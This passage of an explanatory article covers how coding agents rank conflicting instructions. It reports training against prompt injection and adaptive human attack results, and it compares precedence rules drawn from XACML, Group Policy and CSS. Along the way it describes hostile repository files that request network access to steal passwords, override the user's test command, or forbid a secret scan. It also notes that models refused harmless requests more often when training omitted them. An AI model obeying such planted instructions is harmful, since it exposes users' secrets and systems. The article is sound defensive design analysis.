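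Guo and colleagues designed the IH-Challenge dataset to avoid these problems. Each task has a simple instruction in a high-ranking message, such as a requirement to include a certain word, and a short program that checks the answer. A second model plays the attacker:

1. It writes a lower-ranking message intended to make the first model break the instruction.
2. It tries the message on the current version of that model and sees whether the attack worked.
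3. It revises the message and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.
4. The first model then trains on the final message and earns a reward for obeying the higher-ranking instruction.

Some tasks contain harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones, and the model loses its reward if it refuses them. When the researchers left these tasks out, the model refused far more often.

They trained GPT-5-Mini this way and tested it on other conflicts. The table shows how often the model followed the higher-ranking instruction or resisted the injected one.

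| Test | Before training | After training |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Average of 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| System message against user message | 84% | 95% |
| Developer message against user message | 83% | 95% |
| System message against developer message | 86% | 86% |
| OpenAI's fixed set of prompt injections | 44% | 100% |

The improvement on prompt injection is the most encouraging result, because the training tasks were much simpler than an agent's work. The training made GPT-5-Mini modestly worse at ordinary conversation, where its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%.

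A perfect score on a fixed set of attacks doesn't show how well a model resists attackers who can adapt. Guo and colleagues therefore paid 127 people to attack the models on IH-Challenge tasks and let them keep revising their messages. For each combination of model and task type, the attackers who succeeded shared a bounty, usually $510.

| Model | Tasks on which the attacker succeeded | Success rate per attempt |
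| :- | -: | -: |
| GPT-5-Mini | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5-Mini after training | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| The same, with a second model checking its answers | 7.1% | 0.2% |

Training cut the attackers' success by about two thirds, even though they made more attempts against the trained model. People with no special access still attacked it successfully on roughly one task in nine. An attacking model's success rate also kept rising as it trained against a frozen copy of the defender.

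None of these tests covers a conflict between an instruction file and a user request that have the same role. Better hierarchy training can protect a user from a hostile web page that arrives as tool output, but it can't make a model rank a hostile AGENTS.md below the user's request if the harness gives both the same role.

*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) addresses the narrow range of conflicts in existing training data. The researchers trained two small open models on cases where two instructions set incompatible goals. After training, Qwen3.5-9B resisted the lower-ranking instruction 34.3 percentage points more often, and Gemma4-12B 19.4 points more often. Their scores on tasks without conflicts stayed about the same.

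### More levels than roles

A coding agent may need to distinguish between an employer's rules, a user's request, a personal file, a project file, a skill and a web page. Four message roles are too few for that, particularly when the vendor reserves the highest role for itself.

One option is to train for more levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five: the platform's rules, the developer's system prompt, settings for an individual user, the user's message, and data or tool outputs. The project's file has no level of its own. With five levels, the model has to learn how ten pairs rank, and with twelve it would have to learn 66. The order also puts a user's stored settings above the user's current message. That makes sense if an administrator wrote the settings, but it would frustrate users if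 their own preferences from a year ago overrode a new request.

*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a more flexible method, in which the application marks each instruction with a number. A rule at the start tells the model to follow the instruction with the lower number, or the later one if the numbers are equal. Since the numbers don't depend on message roles, one message can contain instructions of different ranks. A harness could use this to rank the files that it now joins into a single text. It would have to remove any such marks already in the files, or a stranger could give their own text the highest rank, much as projects once approved their own MCP servers in Claude Code.

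Models aren't yet good at following such a ranking. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark for the method with 853 tasks and up to 12 levels, and concludes that the problem "remains unsolved". About half the tasks involve coding, and automatic tests and style checkers grade the results. The paper also distinguishes several points at which a model can go wrong. With the company's indentation rule, for example, a model might overlook the rule, find it but decide that the project's rule wins, or decide correctly and still write two spaces.

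### How much protection a learned ranking gives

The case for training rests on results like those of Guo and colleagues. A model that ranks its sources well resists many attacks that no specific rule covers, without interrupting the user. The improvement from training also carried over from artificial tasks to more realistic ones, so trainers don't have to anticipate every attack.

The opposing view is that security shouldn't depend on the model at all. *Agent Security Is a Systems Problem* (2026), a blog post, summarises a position paper by researchers at Google, Cornell, Meta and elsewhere, who argue that engineers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce limits in the system around it. OpenAI doesn't claim that training is sufficient either. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it calls the Spec a target and explains that its models fall short because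 training can't cover every situation, and because a model may learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations. OpenAI recommends several layers of protection.

The evidence favours the view that a learned ranking cannot be a security boundary. An attacker can put one file in a popular repository and wait for many sessions to read it. If a failure rate of 0.4% per attempt applied to that file, a thousand sessions would produce about four successful attacks. The real rate could be much higher or lower, depending on the model and the attack, and nobody can check it in advance as they can check a permission rule.

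Enforced limits also have gaps, because they restrict actions without judging the reasons for them. A harness can block all access to a password file, but it can't easily tell whether a project has a good reason to request an old version of a package. A user who allows package installation has already allowed the old version too. According to another blog post, *IH-Benchmark and the Instruction Hierarchy Gap* (2026), models are weakest against ordinary-looking instructions like this. They resisted obviously destructive instructions in tool output 88 to 97% of the time, but resisted small falsehoods and unwanted disclaimers only about half the time. Better training would help most with these ordinary-looking instructions, which permission rules are least able to catch.

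## Rules for ordering precedence, compared on one example

Training makes a model's ranking of its sources more reliable, but an ordinary program can follow an exact order every time, once its designers have chosen one. Most of the systems described so far use one of four rules: first match, nearest file wins, highest authority wins, or any denial wins. Each rule selects the winning instruction by a different property, such as a file's location or its author, and is safe only if strangers can't easily control that property.

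Suppose an agent starts work in a cloned repository and finds three settings files:

- The organisation's file forbids network access.
- The user's file sets the test command to `make test`.
- The repository's file sets the test command to `make check` and asks for network access.

The request may be legitimate, since the repository's tests might need to download sample data. But an attacker who wanted to send out the user's passwords would make the same request.

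The table shows the result under each rule. It also covers two systems that each combine two rules: Group Policy, which companies use to manage Windows computers, and CSS, the language that controls how web pages look.

| Rule | What decides the winner | Network access | Test command |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| First match: organisation, user, repository | Place in the search order | Forbidden | `make test` |
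| First match: repository, user, organisation | Place in the search order | Allowed | `make check` |
| Nearest file wins | Distance from the code | Allowed | `make check` |
| Highest authority wins | Who supplied the file | Forbidden | `make test` |
| Any denial wins | Whether a rule forbids the action | Forbidden | No answer |
| Any permission wins | Whether a rule permits the action | Allowed | No answer |
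| Stop if several sources apply | How many sources have a rule | Forbidden | Error |
| Group Policy, if the organisation enforces its ban | Distance, unless a policy is enforced | Forbidden | `make check` |
| CSS, if the organisation marks its ban as important | The author, and whether the rule is marked | Forbidden | `make check` |

Most people would probably want the result in the last two rows, where the company's ban holds and the agent runs the tests as the maintainers intended.

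### What a stranger can control

Under first match, the vendor usually fixes the search order, so a stranger can't move a file up the list. The stranger can still supply any value the earlier files leave out, just as an attacker could supply a Windows library missing from the system directory.

If the nearest file wins, the stranger who wrote the repository controls the outcome completely, because they can put a file right beside the code or an even nearer one in a subfolder. pip's preference for the highest version number has the same weakness, since the publisher chooses the number. The nearest file is still the best guide to the right test command, because the maintainers know how their tests work.

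Ranking by authority is much harder to exploit, as long as the program can identify who supplied each file. The program usually uses the file's location to do this, such as a folder that only administrators can write to. The protection fails if a project can change that location, as happened with Codex's settings folder. Even when the protection works, this rule can select a poor test command. If the repository has no `make test`, the agent will report a failure unrelated to the code.

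OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) names several of these rules. OASIS is a standards body, unrelated to Oasis Security, and XACML is a language for writing access policies. Any denial wins under *deny-overrides*, any permission wins under *permit-overrides*, and the first rule that fits the request wins under *first-applicable*.

A stranger's denial wins under deny-overrides, but it can't give the agent a new permission. Permit-overrides is suitable only when everyone who can write a rule is trustworthy. Neither method can choose between two test commands, because XACML policies only permit or deny.

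A denial also has to match the action it is meant to stop. OASIS gives the example of a policy that lets everyone in an engineering department except secretaries change source code. If the department merges with another that calls its secretaries administrative assistants, those assistants gain access that nobody meant to give them. A ban on a list of network commands could fail the same way when somebody installs a command that isn't on the list. For this reason, OASIS recommends denying any request that no policy covers.

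XACML's *only-one-applicable* rule returns "Indeterminate" if more than one policy applies, and the program enforcing the decision must then refuse the request. PEP 708, a rejected Python proposal, would have done much the same for package names. The rule is cautious, but a stranger can cause a conflict just by setting a value. If the user already had a preferred test command, a cloned repository could stop the agent from running any tests by setting a different one.

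In XACML, whoever writes the set of policies chooses among these rules. A coding agent can't take that choice from a project file, because an attacker who wrote the file would choose permit-overrides.

### Group Policy's enforced settings

A large company may have Group Policy settings for the whole organisation, for a site and for individual departments. Windows applies them from the most general to the most specific, and later settings overwrite earlier ones that conflict. Microsoft calls this "last-writer-wins". Microsoft's *Implement GPO scope and inheritance* gives an example in which a domain-wide policy restricts access to the Control Panel and a department's policy reverses the restriction for its own staff.

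An administrator can prevent this by marking the link between a policy and the domain as *enforced*. Microsoft's *Group Policy Processing* explains that policies at lower levels then can't override the enforced policy. A department can normally block settings it would inherit from above, but it can't block an enforced policy. Microsoft recommends enforcement for settings that a company's security policy requires.

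Group Policy therefore lets the nearest setting win in ordinary cases and the higher authority win for a few important settings. In the example, the organisation would enforce its network ban and leave the test command alone. If an administrator forgot to enforce the ban, the repository's request would override it.

That default is reasonable for Windows because administrators write all the policies. The nearest policy usually comes from a department in the same company, and the computer's own local policy ranks lowest. But in a cloned repository, the nearest file may come from a stranger.

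### Why CSS2 reversed the order for important rules

Web browsers have to combine their own default style with rules set separately by a page's author and its reader. The author may want small grey text, while a reader with poor eyesight needs large black text.

By default, the author's rules override the reader's, and the reader's override the browser's. Anyone can mark a rule as important, and important rules follow the reverse order. W3C's *CSS Cascading and Inheritance Level 3* puts the browser's important rules first, then the reader's, then the author's.

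In the first version of CSS, the author won instead if both the author and the reader marked a rule as important. A W3C draft of CSS2 from November 1997 still gave authors much more weight and recommended that browsers let readers turn style sheets off. A reader who only needed larger text might have had to give up the page's whole design. VS Code's trust prompt offers a similar all-or-nothing choice.

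CSS2 reversed the order for important rules in 1998. W3C's *CSS 2 Accessibility Improvements* (1999) explains that the change was meant to ensure the needs of users with disabilities were met. McCathieNevile (2001), who worked for W3C, attributed the change to a review by its accessibility group.

The new order protects a reader's important rules even if a page author marks every rule as important, although the author can then override the reader's ordinary preferences. The model in NVIDIA's test had no such fixed order to stop it from accepting a claim to authority written in a file.

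CSS compares who wrote two rules and whether each is marked important before it compares how specific they are. A web page's author therefore can't override a reader's important rule by writing a more specific one. Among one author's ordinary rules, the more specific rule still wins. Coding agents could similarly let a subfolder's file override the repository's main file but not the user's security settings.

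CSS relies on readers to know in advance what matters to them. That works for someone who needs large text on every page, but less well for a developer, who can't list everything a stranger's repository might ask for.

### Preferences, restrictions and powers

If the organisation had no rule about network access, the agent would allow it under every precedence rule in the table, even deny-overrides, because the only rule that applied would be the one in the repository's file. OASIS's advice to deny requests that no rule covers wouldn't help, since the repository's file covers this one. Precedence rules settle conflicts between sources, so they can't stop a stranger from setting something that no other source mentions.

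The agent also has to consider what kind of thing each file is trying to set. The example suggests a split rule:

- *Preferences* affect how the agent does something it may already do. The nearest file wins.
- *Restrictions* reduce what the agent may do. Anyone may add one.
- *Powers* let the agent do something more. Only a trusted source may grant one.

Here, the trusted sources are the organisation and the user. The organisation's ban is a restriction, so it applies. The two test commands are preferences, so the agent chooses `make check`. The repository's request for network access has no effect by itself. Without the organisation's ban, the agent could ask the user whether to allow access.

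The part of the rule that covers restrictions and powers can be written as a formula. Let $S$ be all the sources and $T$ the trusted ones. Let $G_t$ be the set of actions that source $t$ grants, and $D_s$ the set that source $s$ forbids. The agent may then perform the actions in

$$A = \left(\bigcup_{t \in T} G_t\right) \setminus \left(\bigcup_{s \in S} D_s\right)$$

The first part collects everything a trusted source has granted, and the second removes everything any source has forbidden. A stranger's file is in $S$ but not in $T$, so adding it can make $A$ smaller but never larger. This holds whatever the file contains, but only if the program correctly identifies the trusted sources.

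*Authenticated Workflows* (2026) proves a similar result for policies that control AI agents in companies. It combines policies so that a denial at any layer is final and an additional policy can only narrow what an agent may do. *Agentao* (2026), which describes a harness for agents, takes a similar view that a broader rule allowing an action shouldn't cancel restrictions for a particular task. The harness's permission check can allow an action, ask a person or refuse.

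Claude Code and Codex already follow parts of the split rule. Claude Code applies a project's prohibitions before its permissions, and Codex prevents projects from setting some configuration keys.

The vendor has to decide which kind each setting belongs to, because a file's author could describe a power as a preference. Some settings are easy to misclassify. AppLocker, a Windows feature that controls which programs people can run, combines the rules from all of a company's policies and lets any denial win. But according to Microsoft's *Understand AppLocker rules and enforcement setting inheritance in Group Policy*, the last policy applied decides whether those rules are enforced or violations are only recorded. A department could therefore leave every prohibition in place but stop Windows from enforcing any of them, unless a higher-level policy locked that setting. Any setting that can turn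 off restrictions should count as a power.

### Hostile restrictions

Letting anyone add a restriction lets an attacker interfere. Suppose the organisation has the agent scan its changes for passwords before pushing them to a server. An attacker could put an instruction in the repository that forbids the agent from running the scanner. Under a simple version of the split rule, that ban would win, and the agent might push the changes without scanning them.

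XACML addresses this by letting a policy attach an *obligation* to a permission, which is an action that must happen when the program enforces the decision. OASIS requires the program to deny access if it doesn't understand an obligation or can't carry it out. If the organisation made the scan an obligation of every push, a repository that blocked the scan would also block the push. It would be safer still for the harness to run the scan itself and apply the project's restrictions only to actions the model requests.

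The attacker can still block work by adding instructions to the repository that forbid the agent from reading the code there or running any command. The user will notice this quickly and can stop using the repository. An unwanted permission is worse because it may cause damage before anyone notices.

Users should also be able to see which file imposed a restriction and remove the restriction if it came from the repository. Removing it takes the repository out of $S$ in the formula. The agent regains only what a trusted source had already granted, and the organisation's bans still apply.

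*Authenticated Workflows* is stricter and allows no overrides, because they would invalidate its proofs. Administrators who need an exception create a time-limited group. That makes sense for a company's own rules, but it would be excessive for a restriction that a stranger wrote. A user shouldn't need an administrator's help to have an agent inspect a suspicious file just because the file's author has forbidden it.

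### Preferences that run code

The test command is a much more serious problem for the split rule, because it looks like a preference but the agent will run whatever program it names. If the nearest file always wins, a stranger can choose a command that runs on the user's computer.

Choosing the user's command instead wouldn't help much. `make test` normally runs commands from the repository's own Makefile, and the tests are also the repository's code. A hostile maintainer could make either command run the same program.

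The rule can still work if the agent separates the choice of command from permission to run it. The repository's files may specify `make check` as the correct command, but a trusted source has to grant that permission. The network ban must also cover every program the command starts. If it covers only the agent's own web tools, the tests can still open a connection. The operating system or a container therefore has to enforce the ban.

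*Trident* (2026) describes a more general way to make this separation. In its main example, an agent has to pay someone whose name appears only in an email. A template in the agent's policy fixes the form of the permitted action before the agent reads the email, and the email then supplies the recipient's name. A model selects templates from a library and can make them narrower. For example, if the user asks to spend at most $2,500, the model can lower the payment limit to that amount. It can't write new templates or make existing ones broader.

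A coding agent could use a similar template for tests. The organisation might let the repository supply only one command, which would run in a container with no network access and no passwords. Most users could then run a new project's tests without an approval prompt, and a hostile command would have little to steal.

Fewer settings count as mere preferences under this approach than a list of them would suggest, because a program's path, a server's address or an environment variable can each give the agent a new power. Indentation and the language of the agent's replies are much safer to leave to the nearest file. An organisation can make things easier for its own teams by trusting particular repositories to grant particular powers, but a repository cloned from a stranger shouldn't inherit that trust just because its files have the same names.

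### Plain-language instructions

The split rule is hardest to apply to instruction files. Suppose a sentence in the repository's AGENTS.md reads "Run `make check` before each commit, leave generated files alone and download the latest sample data first." The first instruction is a preference, the second is a restriction and the third is a request for a power. A model could try to separate them, but a hostile author would write the sentence to make that difficult.

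For powers, the harness can check each action the model requests without understanding the sentence that prompted it, so it makes no difference whether that sentence was a polite suggestion or a claim of absolute authority. If the model tries to download the sample data and no trusted source has allowed network access, the harness refuses or, if the organisation permits it, asks the user.

The same should apply when a user tells the agent to follow a README. The user has asked for the job described there, but may not know that it includes uploading a file. The agent can follow the directions and still ask for any permission the user hasn't granted. *Trident* similarly requires the user to confirm a policy change if a task turns out to need more than the user has already authorised. The change must also pass a check and stay within an outer limit.

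Plain-language restrictions, such as the one about generated files, depend on the model to follow them unless someone also writes them as permission rules. Preferences also depend on the model, but a mistake there usually does less harm. Xu and Wu's experiment suggests that a user can influence which instructions the model follows by stating which source should take precedence.

None of this protects the user from harmful choices that the agent already has the power to make, such as installing an old package version with known security flaws. The organisation could turn that particular choice into a restriction by forbidding versions with flaws on a known list. For unlisted flaws, the user still depends on the model's judgement or on someone reviewing the change.
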